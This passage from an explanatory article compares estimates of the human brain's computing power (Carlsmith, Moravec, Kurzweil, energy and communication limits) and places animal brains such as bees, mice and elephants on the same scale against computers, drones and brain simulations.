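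(1,278 × 35 × 128) + 6 × (128 × 35 × 128) ≈ 9.2 million per millisecond.

That is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ for 100 billion. By this estimate, Colossus 2, which peaks at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, couldn't run one human brain. The estimate might even be too low, since it leaves out learning and assumes that the original simulation of the neuron was detailed enough.

Carlsmith discounts the result for several reasons. The researchers thought a smaller network could probably do the job. They also aimed to predict exact voltages and spike times, and the brain may not need that precision. Carlsmith was also wary of relying on one unpublished study, though this concern matters less now that the paper has been published, in 2021.

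His best argument is that the amount of computation needed to predict something is different from the amount of useful computation the thing itself does. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to forecast it. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a test that would address this: train a living neuron to perform a task that a network like theirs can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that the neuron's complexity is useful.

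Other studies have approximated neurons with much simpler models. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to explain 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed neuron simulation; a one-layer network explained 82%. A 2018 study led by Balázs Ujfalussy gave another simulated neuron inputs like those in a living brain. It predicted the neuron's voltage with more than 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single non-linear step. The simulations, inputs and targets differed from those used for the seven-layer network, so these results don't refute it. They do suggest that the amount of computation needed depends heavily on how exactly a program has to match the neuron, and under what conditions.

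A neuron's inputs arrive on dendrites, branches that can process signals before passing them to the cell body. The structure of these branches also gives a reason to expect that their processing adds only a modest amount of computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP and each non-linear step takes ten. Without any processing in the branches, one update takes 1,010 FLOP. With ten branches that each process 100 inputs, it takes 1,120, only 11% more. Because the branches form a tree, they can't all exchange signals with one another, which would take much more computation.

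This argument works less well with Carlsmith's main method, which counts computation only for spikes that arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives about one spike per millisecond. If the program had to update 100 branches every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, the branches could increase the computation a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith considers processing in dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

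### Scaling up from the retina and visual cortex

A different method avoids the question of which biological details matter. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the cost of that job. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres carry its output to the rest of the brain, and he took each fibre to report an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs of the 1990s needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or movement, and the retina seemed to process ten images a second. The calculation is

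1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. He judged the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

That works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that would reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without modelling each one.

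The scaling factor is the weakest step. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Even a full square centimetre of retina would occupy 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only 30,000 times as large. Scaling by neurons instead, with his figures of 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, gives a factor of 1,000 and only 10¹² instructions per second for the brain. Carlsmith considers scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and gets factors from 1,000 to a million. Applying that range to Moravec's estimate for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second for the brain.

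Moravec's figure for the retina may also be too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It adapts to different lighting, anticipates where a moving object will be and can signal that an expected stimulus is missing. Deep networks that more fully predict the retina's output suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up this estimate in the same way gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

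Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the higher range. The networks don't measure the retina's own computation, just as the seven-layer network doesn't measure a neuron's, and the amount of computation they use depends on design choices that nobody has shown to be necessary. The retina is also more specialized than most of the brain and changes less with experience, so it may be a poor basis for estimating the whole brain's computation, however one scales it up.

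Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue played at about Kasparov's level with chips that Moravec rated at a thirtieth of that estimate. This result fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec found plausible, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If it were a thousandth, the same reasoning would put the brain's power at 33 times his estimate.

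The visual cortex performs a more complex task, recognizing images. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network, needs about 10⁹ FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognize about ten images a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. The visual cortex has roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives a first estimate of 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s.

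This estimate is surely too low. The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and people recognize more kinds of object than the network does, from larger images and with fewer strange mistakes. If sorting pictures is 1% of the visual cortex's work, and doing it as well as a person takes ten times the computation, the total rises to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Both adjustments are guesses, and together they multiply the estimate by a thousand.

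Other estimates from this method are similar. Kurzweil got about 10¹⁴ calculations per second from a model of how the brain locates sounds, and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain involved in movement. In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, compared the brain with neural networks for vision, speech and translation and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough. Carlsmith takes the visual-cortex estimates as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low.

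### The energy limit

Physics may also set a ceiling. Landauer's principle, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, says that erasing one bit of information releases at least a minimum amount of heat. Erasing means resetting a memory to a fixed value without keeping a record of what it held. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, it is

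1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

In 2016 Sandberg published a somewhat higher limit, 1.6 × 10²² operations per second. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, Sandberg uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation, less than half the value the formula gives at body temperature.

Converting this into a limit on FLOP/s also requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to match it. If so, 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough. One could argue for a lower limit, since an operation that replaces two 8-bit numbers with one loses about eight bits. Counting eight bits per FLOP lowers the limit to 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

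The argument's weak point is that a physical process can use little energy and still take a lot of computation to simulate. A pendulum swings for a long time with little loss of energy, but a computer needs many operations to predict its path. If the brain uses processes like this, a computer might need more FLOP than the number of bits the brain erases. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight. But some of the experts he consulted were quite confident in it, and he considers it unlikely that the brain's tasks need more FLOP than the limit.

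The true requirement is probably far below the ceiling. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and nerve cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy for the information they handle. If that held for the whole brain, the figure of 6.7 × 10²¹ would fall to between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. These values fall inside Carlsmith's main range but don't confirm it, because a bit isn't a FLOP.

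The seven-layer network seems to overstate how much a neuron computes. It implies that the brain performs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is almost a third of the theoretical maximum, assuming one bit per FLOP. Real neurons seem to be far less efficient than that.

### Communication between neurons

Computers often spend more time moving data than calculating with it, and the brain also devotes a lot of its energy and volume to carrying signals. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and machines by communication. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. It comes from a benchmark that times a supercomputer as it searches a huge random network by following the links, or edges, from point to point. In the brain, the neurons are the points and the synapses are the links, so each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge. The calculation is

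(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

In November 2014, Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, held the record with 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above the low end of the range estimated for the brain. At the prices of the time, matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

The comparison leaves out any processing within neurons. It also treats a spike as carrying no more information than one step of the search, although the exact timing of a spike may matter. The benchmark's network has about 32 links per point, while a neuron has several thousand. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because the work depends mostly on the total number of links. The brain's network may even be easier to handle if most of its connections are short.

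A chart in FLOP/s requires converting the estimate from TEPS. AI Impacts found that a small group of supercomputers had about 1.7 × 10⁹ TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. At that ratio, the brain's estimated computing power is roughly 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, well above the middle of Carlsmith's range.

The AI Impacts calculation starts with synapses times firing rate, as Carlsmith's main method does, although AI Impacts presents its approach as fairly independent of estimates based on computation. The two differ in the last factor, where the conversion amounts to about 590 FLOP per spike and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The 590 comes from the design of supercomputers, not from anything known about neurons. When a machine spends most of its time waiting for data, much of its arithmetic capacity is idle, and the conversion counts that idle capacity as part of the brain's requirement. The TEPS figure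 is more useful without the conversion, as a separate condition that a machine might have to meet. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and hasn't vetted its estimates.

Some of his experts also used communication to argue that a neuron's work must be simple, since a neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and send out about ten. But a low data rate alone doesn't prove this, because a small input can require an enormous calculation. Factoring RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took some 900 years of processor time. Nobody thinks that neurons factor large numbers, so the experts' argument may still be right.

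### Kurzweil's product and the source of the disagreements

Kurzweil also reached his figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ by multiplying synapses, events per second and operations per event. He used the same 10¹⁴ synapses and one operation per event as Carlsmith's low estimate, so the two estimates differ only in the event rate. Kurzweil used 200 events per second because a synapse needs about five milliseconds to reset. His answer would be 10¹⁴ with one event per second and 10¹³ with 0.1.

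Neurons can't fire 200 times per second on average, because Lennie's calculation implies that they would then need far more energy than the whole body uses. The figure of 200 makes more sense as the update rate of a program that recalculates every connection every five milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. Kurzweil's figure is then a reasonable estimate of the computation needed by a program that can't skip inactive connections, but it is at least 200 times too high for one that can.

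Three other estimates help separate the factors. In 1989, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by ten impulses a second. Sarpeshkar used 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, five spikes a second and 50 FLOP per spike, including ten for learning. The last row is AI Impacts' TEPS figure converted to FLOP/s.

| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Operations per event | Total per second |
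|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Sarpeshkar | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | 50 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| AI Impacts, converted | 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1–2 | about 590 | 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The totals for Kurzweil, Merkle and Sarpeshkar are within a factor of six of each other, but they don't support each other because the factors behind them differ. At one event per second, Kurzweil's total would be 10¹⁴, Merkle's 10¹⁵ and Sarpeshkar's 1.2 × 10¹⁶. Kurzweil's high rate made up for his low counts of synapses and operations.

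Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ doesn't fit in the table because he didn't count synapses or spikes. It matches Kurzweil's product at one event per second, but this may be a coincidence, since Moravec's scaling factor could have been anything from 1,000 to a million.

### The case for a lower figure

Carlsmith's main method can produce an estimate well below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if the inputs are lower. A count of 10¹⁵ synapses is probably too high, because it assumes every neuron has the thousands of connections found on large cells in the cortex, and many neurons have far fewer. Lennie's central estimate of the firing rate is also closer to 0.1 spikes per second than to 1. If each spike that reaches a synapse counts as one FLOP, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

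A computer may not need to imitate neurons to do what they do. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation takes far more computation. A program that imitates every spike is like the simulated calculator. Someone who understood what a group of neurons does might write a few lines of code that do the same thing. Some models of dendrites, for example, reduce much of what dendrites do to AND and OR operations.

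The reduction might be a factor of 100, though nobody has derived that number. It would lower the requirement to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s and make 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a cautious upper limit for a well-designed program. An RTX 5090 gaming card peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

Carlsmith finds the case for needing less computing power than his range more convincing than the case for needing more. Groups of neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each neuron may be unnecessary. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow, unreliable parts that could grow inside a skull, and it couldn't start again with a better design. Carlsmith also notes that it's generally easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than to show that no smaller amount would work.

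The main reply concerns hardware. The low figure counts only the spikes that arrive, and these are rare and scattered over 10¹⁴ synapses. AI chips reach their advertised speeds when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, most of which contribute to the result. To run a sparse network in that form, a programmer has to fill the missing connections with zeros. If there are nine zeros for every real synapse and the chip goes through them all 100 times a second, the work comes to

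10¹⁴ × 10 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations per second,

a thousand times the figure that counts only spikes.

If the program skips the zeros, memory becomes the bottleneck. At one byte per synapse, the program must fetch 10¹⁴ bytes a second to process 10¹⁴ spikes a second. An H100 can read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so the program needs about 30 of them, although a tenth of one H100 could do the arithmetic. Storing all the synapses would take 1,250 H100s, since each holds 80 billion bytes. Scattered reads would slow the chips further, because memory delivers data in blocks and most of each block would go unused.

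This is a strong objection to running a synapse-by-synapse copy of the brain on a gaming card, but it matters less if the program doesn't need such a copy. For instance, each small patch of the visual cortex seems to learn to detect edges separately, because its neurons can't use another patch's synapses. A computer can store one edge detector and apply it to the whole image. If most of the brain has this kind of repetition, a program could store and fetch far less than 10¹⁴ bytes.

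Visual cortex may be an unusually favourable case, though, because other regions lack its obvious repetition. Spare synapses might also help people learn from much less data than AI systems need, so a compressed program could match what an adult already knows but be worse at learning new things, which is one of the brain's tasks. The low figure is believable as a count of useful arithmetic, but whether one cheap chip could deliver it depends on a program that nobody has written.

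### How much confidence the figures deserve

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could match the brain at its tasks if it had the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that this would require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These probabilities are his judgments of the evidence, and he stresses that he isn't a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus.

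"More likely than not" only means a probability above 50%, so someone could accept both statements and still think there is a 40% chance that 10¹⁵ falls short. The experts he spoke to weren't a representative sample, and he suspects that his way of finding them favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. Several said that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling or from the tradition in which a scientist trained.

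The four methods also overlap, so they provide less support than four independent estimates would. The communication estimate uses the same synapse counts and firing rates as the mechanistic one. Carlsmith's main evidence for the firing rate is the brain's energy use, which is also the basis of the Landauer-limit estimate. The retina and visual-cortex estimates are more independent, but their scaling factors are so uncertain that they allow almost any answer between 10¹² and 10²⁰.

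A chart that draws the human brain as a single line at 10¹⁵ therefore hides most of the uncertainty. A band from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ fits the evidence better. At its 16-bit peak, one GB300 is 250 times as fast as the bottom of that band, and it would take 40 of them to reach the top.

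## Placing animal brains on the scale

Most animals on these charts have no direct estimate of their brain's computing power. Chart makers instead scale a figure for the human brain or the retina by the animal's brain mass, number of neurons or number of synapses.

Moravec estimated the computing power of insects from neuron counts, rating a housefly at 100 MIPS, and that of larger animals from brain weight. A later article of his, which Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* quotes, equates 0.02 grams of retina with 1,000 MIPS, or 50,000 MIPS per gram. He matched a 2008 personal computer with a guppy, whose brain he put at 0.1 grams, although he had put it at 0.01 grams in an earlier article.

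Moravec's other placements don't all follow these rules. A mouse's brain weighs about 0.42 grams, which comes to 21,000 MIPS, but in 2003 he put the mouse at 300,000 MIPS, which would fit a six-gram brain. He called 1 MIPS insect power, but that is a hundredth of his figure for the housefly. At his rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, it is enough for only 1,000 neurons.

### A bee and a mouse, placed three ways

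For a consistent comparison, put the human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and give it 1,500 grams, 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a review of how insects and their relatives find their way, gives a honeybee worker about 810,000 neurons in roughly one cubic millimetre, which weighs about a milligram. In 2021 an intern at Open Philanthropy, guicost, in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, used a published figure of a billion synapses. The bee's three placements are

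by mass: 10¹⁵ × 0.001 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 7 × 10⁸ FLOP/s,

by neurons: 10¹⁵ × 810,000 ÷ (86 × 10⁹) ≈ 9 × 10⁹ FLOP/s,

by synapses: 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

A mouse has about 71 million neurons, according to a count by the laboratory of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Its synapse total has to be estimated from an assumption. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) cites limited evidence that a given volume of brain has about the same number of synapses in every species. If so, the number of synapses is proportional to brain mass, and the mouse has 2.8 × 10¹⁰. If each mouse neuron instead has as many synapses as the average human neuron, the total is 8.3 × 10¹⁰. The synapse method therefore gives the mouse the same position relative to humans as either brain mass or neuron count, depending on the assumption.

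| Animal | By mass (FLOP/s) | By neurons (FLOP/s) | By synapses (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 7 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁹ | 1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Mouse | 3 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹¹ | 3 to 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Human (assumed) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

The bee's placements differ by about 1.2 orders of magnitude and the mouse's by about 0.5. At the 49% yearly growth that Epoch AI found for AI chips, the bee's range equals nearly seven years on the time axis. Carlsmith's range for the human brain is much wider, at four orders of magnitude, and an error in the human figure also shifts every animal on the chart.

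The neuron counts are also uncertain. The housefly has 340,000 neurons rather than Moravec's 100,000, which would raise its estimate to 340 MIPS. Even for the fruit fly, one of the most closely studied animals, a common figure was 100,000 until *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) reported a count of 199,380.

### Why mass misleads

In 2005, Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent introduced a simple way to count brain cells. They grind the tissue until only loose cell nuclei remain, mix these evenly in a liquid and count the nuclei in small samples. A stain distinguishes the nuclei of neurons from those of other cells. Before this, many textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, but when Herculano-Houzel asked senior neuroscientists for the source of that number, none could cite one.

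*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that neurons become larger and sparser as rodent brains grow, while primate neurons stay about the same size. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as heavy. The capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, while the capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in 52 grams. The capybara therefore ranks above the capuchin on a chart of brain mass but below it on a chart of neuron count, since it has less than half as many neurons.

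The difference is larger for large brains. A 1.5-kilogram rodent brain would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the 86 billion in a human brain. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 35 kilograms. So if computing power depends on the number of neurons, Moravec's conversion from brain mass can't be right for both rodents and primates.

Birds fit even more neurons into a gram of brain. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* cites a count in which parrots and songbirds averaged twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) combined counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. The goldcrest, a 4.5-gram songbird, has 164 million neurons, while a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million, about the same as a golden hamster.

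Brain cell density varies even among bees. In *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, Barrett and Godfrey (2026) counted cells in the brains of a solitary desert bee and found an average of 1.44 million in females and 0.89 million in males, though the female brains were only 12% heavier. The female brains weighed about four milligrams, four times as much as a honeybee's, but had less than twice as many cells, even though the desert bee count includes cells that aren't neurons.

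Energy use gives another reason to compare brains by neuron count rather than mass. Herculano-Houzel's chapter reports that a neuron uses about the same amount of glucose in a mouse, a rat, a squirrel, a monkey, a baboon and a human, whatever its size. If signalling uses energy, a large rodent neuron can't signal much more than a small one, so it must either have fewer synapses than its size suggests or use them less often. Counting synapses without allowing for their activity could therefore place large-brained rodents too high on the scale.

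Total neuron counts can mislead too. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 257 billion neurons in the 4.6-kilogram brain of one adult male African elephant. Scaling by either brain mass or total neurons puts the elephant at about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, three times the human level. But 97.5% of those neurons were in the cerebellum, perhaps because controlling the trunk is demanding. The cerebral cortex had 5.6 billion, compared with 16.3 billion in a human. Scaling by cortical neurons puts the elephant at about a third of the human level.

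Counting only cortical neurons because that puts humans on top would be circular, though. The cerebellum also contributes to cognition, and it holds about 80% of human neurons. A chart of computing power should include the elephant's cerebellum, since whatever it does takes computation, but a chart ranking general intelligence might reasonably leave some of it out.

### Does the order match ability?

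Within some groups, larger brains are associated with better performance. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* reviews studies that found a strong relationship between absolute brain size and both self-control and a combined score on several cognitive tests. Herculano-Houzel cites a 2007 analysis that found the same for general ability among non-human primates. These results support the rough order of a chart that puts a small monkey below a chimpanzee.

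Comparisons between distant groups are less orderly. Horses and cows have brains four to five times as large as a macaque's, but macaques seem much more flexible and inventive. Herculano-Houzel calls the evidence for this anecdotal. Among birds, *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that species with large brains for their body size invent more new behaviours and use more tools. Absolute brain size doesn't predict inventiveness or tool use, since ostriches, emus and turkeys have fairly large brains but do poorly on both.

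Crows and their relatives are the clearest exception. In one test of self-control, food sits inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to reach around to the open end instead of grabbing at the food through the wall. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows did about as well on it as great apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, a 2020 study by Simone Pika and colleagues, tested eight hand-raised ravens on a wide set of tasks designed for apes. By four months of age, the ravens performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans, except on spatial tasks.

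Neuron counts resolve only part of this paradox, although *Bird brains* suggests that they could resolve it, since birds have densely packed neurons and keep a large share of them in the forebrain. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a raven's about 14, a ratio of nearly 29. The raven has about 2.2 billion neurons, and Herculano-Houzel predicts 28 billion for the chimpanzee, a ratio of about 13. Either the tests miss much of what a chimpanzee can do, or the extra neurons do work that the tests don't measure.

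Insects can do a lot with small brains. The smallest wasps have about 10,000 brain cells or fewer, yet they fly, mate and find hosts for their eggs. The World Economic Forum (2019) describes an experiment in which honeybees learned a form of arithmetic. Each bee saw a number of coloured shapes, then chose between two branches of a maze. If the shapes were blue, the correct branch showed one more shape, and if they were yellow, one fewer. The bees chose at random at first, but learned the rules over 100 trials and applied them to new numbers.

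Such a skill may need very little computation. *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* cites a computer model with a single spiking neuron that matched honeybees' success rate on a task about quantity. Bees also seem to count items one at a time, whereas mammals take in a small number at a glance. Medical Xpress (2020) covered another study in which bees and humans took the same test and both learned visual patterns without instruction, but by fundamentally different methods.

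A shared skill is therefore weak evidence of similar computing power. It shows only that each brain has enough for some way of doing the task. A better test would give each species many unrelated tasks, since a shortcut for one is unlikely to help with all the others.

### Bees and neural networks on the same task

guicost compared a bee's computation with a machine's on a similar task, learning to recognize a category of image from very few examples. The bee results came from a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and colleagues. A bee entered a maze and saw a sample image, then flew on to a chamber from which it could see four more images. Each had a tube beside it, and only the tube by the matching image led to sugar water.

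The bees trained for three days on pictures that matched the sample exactly, and each made about 80 rewarded visits. The researchers then tested them with new pictures that matched only by category: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They had done no better with exact matches, probably because the pictures were so far away that a bee saw each at only about 20 by 20 pixels.

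guicost compared the bees with a neural network from 2019 that sorted images of 32 by 32 pixels into five categories after seeing one example of each. The network was right 72.8% of the time, and guicost estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five choices. Better networks existed, but this one was the closest to the bees.

To estimate the bee's computation, guicost applied Carlsmith's method to a million neurons and a billion synapses. The central values were 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s for signals at synapses and 10¹⁰ for deciding when neurons fire. About a third of the brain, the part most involved in learning, seemed relevant, and guicost guessed that a choice took five seconds:

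4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 s = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

The network needed about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per image, a thousand times less.

That ratio depends heavily on the guesses. If the bee decided in half a second, it would fall to 100. If only a tenth of the relevant region worked on the images, it would fall to 10. Carlsmith's range for the computation per spike adds uncertainty in both directions. The bees also had to fly through the maze and discover what the experimenter wanted, while engineers had built and trained the network for this one task. The figures leave out the computation that went into training the network and into the bee's evolution.

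Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment that the advantage should be about 20 rather than 1,000 when predicting how a broadly capable AI would compare with a human brain. Applying the full factor of 1,000 moved the median date in Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI from about 2050 to 2035, but guicost recommended moving it only to 2045.

The study gives some support to placing bees and machines on one scale, since the two could have differed by a factor of a billion and didn't. It gives much less support to any exact conversion rate, because it covers one task and one insect.

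*Putting a bug in ML* (2018) describes a model of the part of a moth's brain that learns smells, and tests it on recognizing handwritten digits. With one to ten examples of each digit, the model beat standard machine-learning methods, including ordinary neural networks. This suggests that bees' ability to learn from few examples may come partly from how their neurons connect, which a chart of computing power doesn't show.

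### Children and AI agents in an animal test

The Animal-AI environment tests a broader set of abilities. Researchers in Cambridge and London released it in 2019 as a simulated arena with food, walls, ramps and movable objects. Its 900 tests adapt experiments from animal psychology. In some, the agent must detour around a transparent barrier, and in others it must remember food that has rolled out of sight. Teams entered AI agents in a competition without seeing the tests in advance.

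In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave a selection of these tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared the children's results with those of 30 of the competition's agents. The children and the agents did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were much better at detours, at working out by elimination where food must be, and at remembering hidden objects. Both groups did poorly when they had to use tools.

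In 2024 another team had language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, control the agent. The models completed some tests without special training, but the children still did better. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is a poor guide to AI in late 2026.

These comparisons are useful for finding which abilities an agent lacks, but they don't place it at the level of a particular animal. In the original experiments, the animals dealt with real food and barriers using bodies they had controlled all their lives, while the agents worked in a simulation. An agent that could solve the problem behind a test might still fail because it controls its simulated body badly.

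### Piekniewski's objection

On his blog, Filip Piekniewski compared the insect level on Kurzweil's chart with what machines can do. He read the chart as predicting that a $1,000 computer would match an insect brain in 2001. A bee can fly for miles in unfamiliar country, find a certain kind of flower, collect nectar and return to the hive, many times a day. A drone with those abilities would be very valuable in war, yet in 2024 the drones in Ukraine were still under remote control. Piekniewski concluded that the chart was at least 23 years off and that human-like intelligence shouldn't be expected before the late 2040s.

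One of the objection's two claims is that $1,000 bought as much computing power as an insect brain uses. Kurzweil's formula gives 4.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2001. guicost's central estimate for a bee is about 1.3 × 10¹⁰, three times as much, and the high end of Carlsmith's method gives about 10¹². So 2001 was a reasonable date for the central estimate but too early for the high one. By 2025, the RTX 5090 gaming card provided 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per $1,000, roughly a hundred times the high estimate.

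The hardware could still fall short of a bee's brain if insect neurons are far more complicated than Carlsmith's method assumes. If each of a bee's neurons needed as much computation as the seven-layer network that imitates a cortical neuron, the bee's brain would need 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 150 times what $1,000 bought in 2025. But that network probably overstates the computation needed even for the large mammalian neuron it was built to imitate.

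Piekniewski has a better case on the other claim, which is about behaviour. No $1,000 computer of 2001 could make a drone forage like a bee. Kurzweil could answer that he expected software to come later than hardware. But that answer gets weaker with time, because $1,000 now buys about 23,000 times as much computing power as his formula gives for 2001. If programmers can't produce a bee's behaviour with that much computing power, either the brain estimate is too low or computing power was never the main obstacle.

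By 2025 drones could do several of the things a bee does. In 2024 researchers at Delft University of Technology demonstrated a 56-gram drone that retraced routes of up to 100 metres indoors, using a method based on insect navigation and about a kilobyte of memory. In April 2025 a drone from the same university, using one camera and an onboard computer, beat champion human pilots in a race in Abu Dhabi. Ukrainian companies were selling devices that steer a drone over the last few hundred metres to a target the pilot has chosen.

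Each of these drones did only part of the job. The small one followed a route it had already flown, the racing drone flew a marked course, and the military drones left the choice of target to a person. A bee does the whole job, in changing weather, with a brain that weighs a milligram. But the use of remote control doesn't only reflect technical limits. A bee that picks the wrong flower loses a few seconds, while an attack on the wrong target can kill the wrong people, so armies have reason to keep a pilot in charge.

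Piekniewski's date for human-like AI doesn't follow from the delay with insects. The date depends on machines matching animals in the order of the chart, with the same delay at each level. Machines haven't kept to that order, since language models could write working programs before any drone could forage like a bee.

### What brain simulations cost

In October 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model that ran on a laptop. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs as charge, which gradually leaks away, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and lead to feeding movements. About 90% of the predictions they checked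 matched experiments on flies.

Carlsmith's values for synapses put the fly at

5 × 10⁷ × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 5 × 10⁶ to 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s,

which a laptop can easily supply. But the model's synapses don't change with experience, and it had no body to control. The low cost of running it therefore doesn't prove that a laptop can do everything a fly's brain does.

The most detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex cost far more. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions ran a model with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Each neuron had many separate compartments, so that the model could follow electrical activity along its branches. One second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to simulate. Fugaku's Linpack speed is 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the simulation used at most about

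32 × 4.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

for each second of activity. Carlsmith's values for 26 billion synapses give only 3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is lower by a factor of between five million and five billion.

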